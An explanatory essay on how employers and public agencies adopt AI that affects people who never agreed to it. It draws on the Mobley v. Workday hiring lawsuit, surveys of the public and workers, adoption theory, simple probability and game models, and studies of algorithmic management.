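# How institutions adopt AI that affects people who never agreed to it

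## Who adopts AI and who is affected by it

Employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, rate employees' work and check claims for benefits. Most of the people affected had no part in the decision to use it. Someone who distrusts AI and has never opened a chatbot can still miss out on an interview or a benefit payment partly because of a computer-generated score.

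In hiring, for example, an applicant might submit a résumé through a page that carries the company's name, but the software behind it may well come from Workday, a US firm. More than 11,000 organisations use Workday's personnel software, according to the television station KEYT. If the company has turned on a Workday feature called Candidate Skills Match, the software extracts the skills from the job posting and the résumé, compares them, and grades the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer can receive this grade before a recruiter has opened the résumé.

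Those details come from a lawsuit that Derek Mobley, a jobseeker over 40, filed against Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts his claim that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 positions at companies that use Workday's platform and been rejected every time. Four more plaintiffs over 40 say they submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed, for the time being, as a collective action, which others in the same position can join. The court has not found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and a spokesperson told reporters that the order "relies on allegations, not evidence".

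The phrase "using AI" doesn't distinguish between three roles in this case. The employer is the adopting organisation, which pays for the software and decides which features to turn on. The recruiter is the operator, meaning the employee or official who works with the system's output; in other settings the operator is a manager or a caseworker. The applicant is the person affected, meaning someone whose job, claim, application or case the output bears on, whether or not they use AI themselves. Workday is a fourth party, the vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's latest court filings, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

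The roles differ mostly in what each party can see and undo. An employer can turn Candidate Skills Match off. A recruiter often had no more say in the purchase than the applicant did, but she can see the grade and may be free to ignore it (how often operators do so is a contested empirical question). The applicant sees neither the setting nor the grade. The same person can also hold more than one role. A recruiter is an operator when she screens applicants, but she is also an affected person if her employer uses software to rate how fast she clears applications.

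Much of the argument in court concerns how large a role the software plays in hiring decisions. An automated decision takes effect without a person weighing the case, while decision support gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Workday says its tools cannot reject anybody without some participation by the employer, which would make them decision support. The court accepted that this might be true but thought it did not settle the matter, because Mobley's theory is that the software participates in the decision, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections". On that view, an applicant whom the software graded "low" could count as someone denied a recommendation. The court left open whether a grade of "fair" or "good" would count too.

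### Rules, learned models and language models

"AI" covers systems that have little in common technically. The simplest apply a fixed rule that somebody wrote, such as discarding every job application without a nursing licence, which a spreadsheet could do. A learned model uses past examples supplied by its developers to derive a way of weighing the features of new cases. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the hiring vendor pymetrics, which trained models of this kind on how an employer's current staff played a set of online games. A language model, the type of system behind chatbots, has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to written instructions. An employer can give it a résumé and a job description and ask for a grade with reasons.

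These systems go wrong in different ways. Anyone who obtains a fixed rule can read it, apply it to their own case and point to the mistake. A learned model may have no single reason for its result, and unfairness may show up only as a pattern across thousands of cases. A language model generates fluent reasons for its grade, but they may not match what produced it, and rewording the same résumé can change the result. Organisations also combine these types of system. For example, a pymetrics model produced a score between 0 and 1, and a fixed cut-off at 0.5 turned it into "recommend" or "do not recommend".

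The distinction also matters legally. The court let Mobley's claim proceed partly because he had plausibly alleged that Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". Workday says that Candidate Skills Match uses "artificial intelligence" to parse documents, but that term could describe either a learned model or a language model. Evidence about one kind of system does not apply to another, so anyone describing a particular case has to specify which kind the organisation was using.

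### What consent would take

The applicant submitted the form, but consent that would justify what happens to her requires more. Before she applies, she needs to know that software will grade her, what it looks at and what happens if she gets a poor grade. She needs a usable alternative, such as a recruiter who reads her application in the ordinary way, in about the same time and with the same chance of an interview. She must also be able to refuse the software, or change her mind later, without any disadvantage.

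An ordinary online job application gives the applicant little chance to refuse grading by software. Each employer chooses its own settings, so two vacancies can look identical on the screen when only one of them leads to a grade. If she withdraws to avoid the software, she also gives up her chance at the job. Applying elsewhere helps only if the next employer doesn't use something similar.

Several other things are mistaken for consent, most commonly notice. A line on the careers page saying that the company uses AI gives a job applicant only part of the information, and even if she understood the process fully, she might have no way to avoid it. Notice is still useful, because people can hardly challenge a grade they do not know exists.

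When a job applicant ticks a box to accept terms of service, the tick shows that she wants to apply but very little about her view of the software. Ticking looks more like agreement because she does something, but she can't submit the form without it. Applicants who detest the software but need the work therefore tick the box, as do those who welcome it.

Authorisation by a legislature is different from individual consent. A parliament can pass a law that allows a benefits agency to check claims by computer, and the law binds even claimants who voted against the government that passed it, much as tax law does. Such a law can be a good basis for the agency's conduct, but it is a collective decision. Calling it the claimant's consent hides that she may never have had a choice.

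An employer could fairly answer that it never asked applicants to consent to its old methods either. Nobody signed up for the recruiter who skimmed each résumé for ten seconds, or for the manager who preferred graduates of his own university. That is true, and it means the absence of consent does not by itself make a use of AI wrong. It does take one justification off the table. An organisation that cannot point to the applicant's agreement has to defend the software on other grounds: that it is accurate, that it treats groups fairly, that somebody will explain a result and correct a bad one. Mobley's age claim is in fact an argument of this sort. To win it he must show a disparity between age groups, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it, and permission does not come into it. (Data-protection law has its own tests for consent, and many uses of AI are lawful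 without any.)

### What the public thinks

Most Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. When asked how much control they had, 57% answered little or none, 30% some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% a year before, while 17% were comfortable with what they had.

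Most respondents in the same survey accepted some uses of AI, so their answers about control shouldn't be read as a wish to keep it out. 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with daily activities, and 70% thought it should play at least a small part in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, a use that affects people who did not choose it. The question about control was also very broad, so respondents may have been thinking of anything from an employer's screening software to the AI summaries on a search page.

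Chatbot use has since grown, from 33% of US adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% a positive one; most of the rest expected both equally. The users and the pessimists are unlikely to be entirely separate groups, because younger adults are especially likely to use AI, and 48% of those under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. So a person's own use of a chatbot is poor evidence that they approve of what institutions do with AI.

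Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a newer poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September 2026, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

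### How often a person meets AI that others chose

A feeling of having little control might simply be wrong, if few institutions used AI or if people could easily steer round those that did. Some arithmetic helps. Let *a* be the probability that any one institution uses AI on a person's case, and *n* the number of institutions that the person deals with. A given institution does not use it with probability 1 − *a*. If the institutions choose independently of one another, the probability that none of them uses it is (1 − *a*)^*n*, and the probability that the person meets AI at least once is

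1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

With *a* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the chance of meeting AI at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Almost everyone meets it, even though seven institutions in ten don't use it on average. Avoiding one of the ten institutions only lowers the chance to 96%. A person would have to deal with just one institution to bring the chance below one half.

The assumption that institutions decide independently is strong and probably false. Employers in the same industry copy each other, branches follow a head office, and customers of one vendor receive the same update. In every row of the table, *a* is 0.3, so a person meets AI at three of ten institutions on average. Only the number of institutions that decide together changes between rows.

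| How the ten institutions decide | Chance of meeting AI at least once | Average number of AI-using institutions, for a person who meets any |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 97% | 3.1 |
| In five pairs | 83% | 3.6 |
| In two groups of five | 51% | 5.9 |
| All together | 30% | 10 |

Correlation lowers the chance of meeting AI at all, then, and makes it harder to escape for those who do meet it. In the last row 70% of people never come across it and the other 30% find it everywhere, so "apply elsewhere" is useless advice to exactly the people who need it. Holding *a* fixed is also artificial. A vendor that turns on a feature for all its customers at once makes adoption more correlated and more common in the same stroke. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and at that level a single application is very likely to meet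 one whatever the correlation. (Whether the tools then agree about whom to reject is a separate matter, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raised and Bommasani and colleagues tested.)

People can encounter AI without losing anything because of it. Suppose 200 people apply for one job and software grades them all. With or without the software, 199 of them won't get the job. If the grades lead the employer to hire a different person, the result changes for two people, the one who gets the job and the one who would have. If the recruiter ignores the grades, or would have ranked the applicants the same way unaided, the result changes for nobody. Proving harm therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. However, a legal claim may require something less than a lost job. The court described the alleged injury as having to compete "on unequal footing".

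In filings from November 2026, Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after employers reject them, so their accounts would look alike at both sets of employers even if the software did a good deal of harm. A fair test would compare rejection rates by age for all applicants, either at similar employers with the feature on and off or at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on. According to Bot Mutiny, the data that the plaintiffs have obtained from Workday do not include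 applicants' ages.

The first point is stronger, though the company's own count both supports and weakens it. About 18% of the employers in that comparison had a feature on. If that share held generally and employers chose independently, someone who sent out ten applications would have an 86% chance of applying to at least one employer with a feature on. This figure is rough because the employers are not a random sample, and one that turns a feature on may not use it for every vacancy. Even a plaintiff who very likely encountered the software may be unable to show that it graded her, because the employer and the vendor hold the records that would settle the question. On March 9, 2027, the court is due to hear Workday's motion to break up the collective action and the plaintiffs' motion to certify their proposed classes.

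## How organisations adopt AI and how individuals do

A jobseeker who asks a chatbot to edit her résumé has adopted AI, and so has the employer that turns on Candidate Skills Match to grade it. She can stop at any time without affecting anyone else, but the employer's choice applies to every applicant until someone with access to the settings changes it.

Everett Rogers, the US sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations* (first published in 1962), sorted adoption decisions by who makes them. El Malouf and Bahemia (2023) describe his categories in a review also titled *Diffusion of Innovations*. In an optional decision, an individual adopts or rejects an innovation independently of what others do. In a collective decision, the members of a group decide by consensus. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or technical experience decide for the rest. Rogers also described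 contingent decisions, which people can make only after an earlier decision. If a benefits agency buys a tool that drafts letters and lets each caseworker choose whether to use it, the agency makes an authority decision. Each caseworker then makes an optional decision that is contingent on the agency's, while the claimants who receive the letters have no part in either decision.

In individual adoption, a person chooses to use a tool and can reverse that choice. In authority adoption, the people in charge of an organisation make a decision that binds others who had no part in it. Rogers thought authority decisions produced the fastest adoption, which makes sense because fewer people need persuading.

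Rogers's theory fits individuals better than organisations. He called the last 16% of people to adopt something "laggards", and acknowledged that research in his field tended to assume everyone ought to adopt, and to blame individuals for not doing so. El Malouf and Bahemia add that the theory has no specific variables for the things that tie organisations to a technology, such as common standards and money already spent.

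### Why people take up a tool, and why they drop it

The best-known account of individual adoption is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It predicts whether someone will intend to use a system from how much they think it would improve their performance at work (usefulness) and how little effort they think it would take to use (ease of use).

Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared this model with seven others by following staff in four organisations for six months after new software was introduced. Usefulness, or a close equivalent, was the strongest predictor of intention to use the software in every model that included it. Ease of use mattered just after training, but its effect then faded. Use was voluntary in two of the organisations and compulsory in the other two. The opinions of bosses and colleagues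 affected intentions only where use was compulsory, and this effect faded with experience.

People used the software to different degrees even when it was compulsory. Intentions and people's sense of control over their use together accounted for 35% to 39% of the variation in later use, in compulsory and voluntary settings alike. Other studies of compulsory systems disagree about how well the model applies. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Venkatesh and Davis, 2000) added social influence to the model and found that the extended version worked for two voluntary and two compulsory systems. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) studied compulsory use in banking and found that the usual relationships between the beliefs changed.

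All of this research is about users. An applicant graded by software is not its user, so the model does not include her opinion of it.

People's beliefs about usefulness can also be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. Before the main task, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 such predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both and some did neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus on ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within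 five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

The model predicted more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Participants who saw both the model's predictions and a human's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to bet on it than those who had not seen it perform. Participants who had never seen the model's results trusted it more than they trusted themselves, so the aversion seems to have come from seeing it make mistakes. Seeing a human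 make larger mistakes had no comparable effect.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

These experiments gave participants the right answer after each prediction, which an employer rarely gets. An employer that turns down an applicant with a "low" grade almost never finds out how she would have done in the job. Its managers may therefore remain quite willing to trust the model, like the participants who had not yet seen it err.

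### What newer studies find

Researchers have largely given up the idea that people are averse to algorithms in general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Chen Chen and colleagues, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People modestly preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often want a human doctor even if software reads the images more accurately, because they feel medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances.

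In hiring, this finding suggests that employers and applicants could disagree about using the software even if neither has misjudged it. An employer with 5,000 applications may see a sorting task that needs no personal treatment. An applicant with a good reason for a gap in her résumé will probably think otherwise, but only the employer decides whether to use the software.

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people are neither generally averse to AI nor generally appreciative of it. They underuse good systems because they cannot see how the systems work, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind them. They also over-rely on poor systems. He warns against treating every refusal as a mistake, since some people refuse on principle.

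A small experiment suggests that people may give broadly similar weight to advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise. One measure was how far they moved towards the recommendation, as a share of the gap between it and their first forecast. Someone who first forecast 100, received advice of 140 and settled on 116 would score 0.4. The averages were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A different estimate from the same experiment was 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. Because there were so few participants and the order depends on the measure, these differences are weak evidence that people favour any one source.

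### Why distrust counts for less in an organisation

A person who chooses to use a chatbot gets the time it saves and suffers from its mistakes. When an organisation adopts AI, the benefits and harms usually fall to different people. The executive who buys screening software gets credit for the savings, while an applicant it wrongly rejects suffers most of the harm from that error.

Suppose software saves an employer an amount *s* on each application. Let *p* be the extra probability, compared with the old method, that it wrongly rejects somebody, *L* the loss to that person, and *b* the share of the loss that comes back to the employer through lawsuits, bad publicity or a good worker missed. The employer gains from the software as long as

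*s* > *b* × *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *s* / (*bL*).

If, to use invented figures, the saving is $4, the loss is $1,000 and the employer bears 5% of the loss, the employer gains as long as the extra error rate is below 8%. If it bore the whole loss, that threshold would be 0.4%. A manager who suspects an extra error rate of 2% and one who suspects 6% will both buy the software, although the second distrusts it much more. Making the employer liable for half the loss would lower the threshold from 8% to 0.8%, and neither manager would buy it. The old method also made errors, and if the software makes fewer, *p* is negative and applicants as a group gain along with the employer.

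Organisations also face outside pressure to adopt AI. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as governments, large customers and funders (who may attach penalties to their money). Imitative pressure arises when managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that look successful. Professional pressure comes from shared training, associations and consultants, which spread the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. Any of these pressures can lead an organisation to adopt AI without evidence that it works.

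The theory that these pressures drive AI adoption is better developed than the direct evidence for it. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) cites research from Saudi Arabia in which government support affected AI adoption directly, through regulation and policy, and indirectly, through senior managers and competition between firms. *Organizational and Individual Innovation Decisions in an Interorganizational System* reports a survey of government health workers across 1,849 agencies in Bihar, India. Most of the workers' advisers worked elsewhere, and the advisers' attitudes had more influence on people who decided for a whole agency than on those who decided only about their own work. This is consistent with imitation, although the innovations studied were not AI.

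Distrust can still change how an organisation adopts AI, at least when it comes from insiders. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* is a case study of a European airline that introduced AI in three areas of its operations. Some employees judged the systems by calculation and repeatable performance, while others asked whether the output suited the situation and who would answer for it. Their trust and distrust influenced whether the airline handed a task to the software or kept people working alongside it. A study of one company that did adopt AI cannot show how often distrust prevents adoption.

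### A game between two firms

Competition can lead firms to adopt a tool even if all of them would be better off without it. Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to buy screening software. In each cell of the table, firm A's payoff comes first.

| | Firm B refrains | Firm B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When two rival firms, A and B, are deciding whether to adopt AI, a firm that adopts alone cuts its costs and takes business from the other. If both adopt, neither gains an advantage, and each still has to pay for the software and deal with its faults. The outcomes for each firm can be ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A does better by adopting whether B refrains (4 rather than 3) or adopts (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had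 adopted, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the managers of both firms dislike the software, and their worry or embarrassment about adopting it lowers each firm's payoff by *d*. The payoff from adopting is then 4 − *d* compared with 3 in one case, and 2 − *d* compared with 1 in the other. In both cases the firm still adopts whenever *d* is less than 1, so mild distrust doesn't change the decision even when everyone in charge shares it. The applicants do not appear in the table, and their losses affect the decision only if they change a firm's payoffs.

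Payoffs in real markets can differ from those in this game. The software may be good enough that both firms gain when both adopt, getting, say, 3.5 each. Adoption would then not be a trap for the firms, though it could still harm applicants. The software may also be so poor, or so little use to a particular business, that a firm adopting alone gets less than 3. If a lone adopter got 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each firm would want to match the other, so both refraining and both adopting would be stable outcomes. A vendor's claim that "everyone is moving to AI" could then lead both firms to adopt by making each expect the other to.

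Firms also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each refrains from adopting until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. Let *δ* be the value a firm places on a dollar next year relative to a dollar now. Refraining for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while adopting first is worth 4 now and 2 a year afterwards, or 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint pays if *δ* is at least one half, a condition two patient firms could meet without much difficulty. It is much harder to meet with fifty firms that cannot see each other's software settings, and an explicit agreement between competitors may break competition law. A firm might instead advertise human review, if enough applicants or customers care about it.

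A public benefits agency does not compete for claimants, so the game does not describe it. Tight budgets and instructions from ministers can still push it to adopt AI.

### Buying a tool and using it

An organisation's leaders can put software on every desk without changing much of the work done there. In 1999 the information-systems researchers Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer used the term "assimilation gap" for the difference between the number of organisations that have acquired a technology and the number that have deployed it. If 80 firms have bought a tool and 30 have deployed it, the gap is 50 firms. They expected wide gaps where a technology is hard to learn and where its value depends on others using it. Firms then buy it early because they expect it to become standard, but struggle to deploy it or delay doing so.

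Counts of purchases can exaggerate how many people AI affects, because buyers don't always switch on the features they have bought. In Workday's own comparison of employers, only about 18% had switched on one of the disputed features. Surveys of firms have a similar weakness. Übellacker cites a figure of 55% for organisations using AI in at least one unit or function in 2023. By that measure, a company with a single team trying out a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to screen every applicant.

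The gap can also run the other way, when staff use tools that their employer never bought.

### Public workers who chose for themselves

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a great deal of such use. The survey, led by the Alan Turing Institute in London, covered 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. It had separate questions on generative AI, such as ChatGPT, and decision-support AI, such as systems that sort patients by urgency. People who had tried a tool and stopped were counted as having used it.

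| Region | Had used generative AI | Had used decision-support AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 25% | 36% |
| US | 70% | 32% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 65% | 26% | 19% |
| South Africa | 84% | 62% | just over 50% |

The gap is most striking in the EU, where 65% of respondents used generative AI but only 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI of any kind. Staff seem to be adopting chatbots, at least, without waiting for managers to decide. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that workers are leading much of the adoption, and suggest that consumer tools let them bypass the purchasing process through which public bodies normally acquire technology.

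The figures for decision support are harder to interpret. A caseworker who can open ChatGPT on her own can hardly install a system that ranks every claim by risk. Yet in the EU and South Africa, more people had used decision-support AI than said their organisation had adopted AI. Some may have stopped using it or used it in an earlier job. Others may not know what their employer has formally adopted, particularly when AI is added to software they already had. The researchers report giving respondents a definition of decision support that used medical examples, but teachers were the largest group in the sample, so people may have broadened the category in different ways.

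The sample has other limits. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and its members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average public employee. They offered the questionnaire only in English, including in Germany, France and Spain. They did not weight the answers to match each country's public workforce, and the South African respondents were younger and more often worked in technology. The results are reasonable evidence that many public workers had used chatbots their employers had not provided, but poor evidence of the exact share in any country or of how the countries rank.

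The number of workers who use AI is also a poor measure of how many members of the public it affects. More than 70% of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and over half used it to read or edit documents. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. By contrast, a scoring system that head office switches on can affect every claim an agency receives, even if few of its staff ever open it. In the same agency, staff can take up chatbots on their own while head office introduces a scoring system.

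When a caseworker chooses to use a chatbot, the claimant has no say. In social welfare and housing, 49% of respondents had used generative AI, often for meeting minutes. Suppose a claimant explains that she missed an appointment because her child was in hospital, and the chatbot's summary leaves out the reason. The next official to open her file sees only a missed appointment. The caseworker can stop using the chatbot at any time, but the claimant may not know that it exists. She may be worse off than if the agency had adopted the chatbot itself, because an agency that keeps no record of its staff's chatbot use cannot tell her about it. Only 8% of the British respondents knew of their government's guidance on generative AI, a framework published more than a year earlier.

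### When the employer insists

Employers can come to expect AI use that began as voluntary. Around 30% of the generative AI users in the survey said the technology had increased what their employers expected of them, and in South Africa more than half said so.

Some private employers have made AI use compulsory. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that everyone was now expected to use AI. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for missing a deadline to start using the company's AI coding tools.

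When employers require staff to use AI, the amount of use no longer shows whether staff think a tool is any good. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) describes workshops in which 15 designers of digital products discussed hypothetical situations, including an order from above to use AI. The designers weighed the time they would save against their skills, the rigour of their work and who would be responsible for it, and they saw adoption as something they could do selectively. Because the group was small and the order was hypothetical, the study is better evidence of how such workers reason than of what they do when their jobs depend on it.

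When an organisation requires its staff to use an AI tool, their position becomes closer to that of the people it affects, since neither group can refuse it. The requirement also removes a source of variety in how people are treated. An applicant may happen to get a recruiter who reads résumés unaided if recruiters choose for themselves, but not if the employer requires them all to use the same tool.

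## Employers: software that assigns, monitors and rates work

Employers also run software that plans shifts, times work and scores the results, though their staff never open it. Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that fully or partly takes over a manager's job of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. It is best known from delivery and ride-hailing apps, but *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) describes its rapid spread into logistics, retail and healthcare.

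### One worker's shift

A warehouse picker, who collects items for customers' orders, carries a handheld scanner that records what she scans and when. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), warehouses regularly use algorithms to calculate employees' productivity and the pace they must keep, and then check that pace against the scanner data. The picker may not be able to see the record her scanner creates. She can hardly avoid being timed by refusing to use the scanner, because the warehouse needs the same scans to track its stock.

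The software also sets her shifts and her target. She sees both on a screen but may not see how they were set. She can ask a supervisor to change a shift, but the target is harder to contest, particularly if it depends on other people's work. Suppose the software resets the target each month to the team's median rate from the previous month. Pickers who speed up to meet one target can then raise the next, including for colleagues who were already working as fast as they safely could. Pickers who are happy with the monitoring can therefore make the target harder for colleagues who are not.

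Next, the software turns her scans into a rating. Suppose she picks 630 items in a seven-hour shift, the target is 100 an hour, and the software flags anyone below 95% of the target. Her rate is 90 an hour, so it flags her. But if a conveyor had stopped for 40 minutes and the software excluded that time, her rate would be about 99 an hour and it would not flag her. To contest the rating, she needs the formula and proof that the conveyor stopped, and her employer holds both.

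The rating then goes to a manager, who may offer a bonus, issue a warning or ask what happened. Outside app-based work, most of these systems support a person's decision, so talking to the manager is the picker's best chance to explain about the conveyor. This helps only if the manager can find out what produced the score. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*, a chapter of a committee report, describes an insurer that could not tell union members what data certain changes were based on, because it did not understand how AI had informed those changes. Alysia Blackham, an academic, told the same committee that many workers learn about automated decisions or surveillance only after experiencing them or losing their jobs.

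App-based workers may lose their accounts without a conversation. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

### How many employers use it

In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers said which of 15 uses of software their firms had adopted. Four were for instructing workers, such as allocating shifts. Seven were for monitoring them, including their speed, their location and the tone of their calls. Four were for evaluating them, including leaderboards and penalties for poor performance.

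| Country | Any use | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use more of these tools at once. More than three-quarters of US managers reported at least ten of the 15.

These figures include software that few people would call AI. The OECD's definition covers software that only collects data on workers, so a firm with an electronic time clock could count as an adopter. A shift planner that follows fixed rules also counts. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition. Narrower questions produce much lower numbers. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, cites a 2024 European survey in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management, and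 a Eurobarometer figure of 51.3%.

Firms are less likely to adopt the tools with more serious consequences. Across all six countries, 23% used software to reward good work and 14% to penalise poor work. The largest national difference was in monitoring workers' conversations and communications. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, 55% of US firms did this, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan.

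Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, crediting more information, greater speed and more autonomy. This is weak evidence that the decisions were better, because more data may make a manager feel better informed without making her judge people more accurately. Nearly two-thirds of these managers also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, while 27% said they could not follow the software's logic and 27% worried about inadequate protection of workers' health. A worker who appeals a rating may therefore find that her manager doesn't know how the software produced it or who is accountable for it.

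Firms that had not adopted any of the tools most often gave high cost as the reason. In Japan and the four European countries, staff resistance came second and concern for workers third, while in the US a lack of skills came second. Workers' objections can evidently help keep software out. But these answers come only from firms that didn't adopt the tools, so they don't show how often other firms met resistance and adopted them anyway.

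### Why quitting is a weak form of refusal

A picker who cannot refuse the software can still resign. Whether that protects her depends on what leaving costs and what she finds at the next job. Let *h* be the harm the software would do her if she stayed, *c* the cost of changing jobs, and *a* the share of other suitable employers that use the same kind of software. If she cannot tell in advance which ones do, leaving spares her the harm with probability 1 − *a*. It is worth it only if

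(1 − *a*) × *h* > *c*, or equivalently *h* > *c* / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 35%, the European average for evaluation tools, the harm an employer imposes has to be about one and a half times the cost of leaving before she has enough reason to go. At the US figure of 90%, it has to be ten times the cost. The calculation is rough, since two evaluation tools can differ a lot and rates within one industry may be well above or below the national average. It also assumes she has no other reason to leave.

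Resignations put some pressure on employers, especially when workers are scarce and *c* is low. Excessive monitoring tends to go with lower job satisfaction and higher staff turnover, according to a 2021 review cited by the EU's researchers. But an employer may not know that people are leaving because of the software, and resigning is hardest for the workers who can least afford to lose a month's pay.

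Refusing a single task can be risky as well. Platform drivers told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because turning them down could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

### What workers report

Workers report less algorithmic management than one might expect from the OECD's figures for firms. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Software allocated working time for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. It set rewards for 13%, and for 7% it could cancel shifts because of poor scores. Monitoring was more common. Employers digitally tracked the hours of 37% of workers, watched 14% through cameras and monitored the calls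 or emails of 12%.

The gap arises partly because a survey of firms counts a company as an adopter even if it uses the software on only a few staff. Workers can also report only the software they know about, which the researchers acknowledge may lower their figures.

Only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. The share was above 60% in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland, where monitoring is heavy, and below half in Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium, where it is lighter. Telling workers about monitoring therefore does not seem to be associated with less of it.

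For the Human Technology Institute's *Invisible bystanders*, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney and a polling company held interviews and focus groups with Australian nurses, retail workers and federal public servants in early 2024, and asked participants to keep online journals for two weeks. According to the summary in the institute's *Disconnected AI* (2025), many participants felt that employers were imposing AI on them. Most were deeply uncomfortable with surveillance at work and had very little confidence that employers would use it in workers' interests. Participants did welcome tools that removed dull tasks or made work safer. Most had not thought much about where their workplace used AI, and many described ordinary software when asked about AI. This small qualitative study cannot show how common these views are, but it suggests that workers' accounts are not a reliable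 guide to how much AI their employers use.

### Benefits, health and pay

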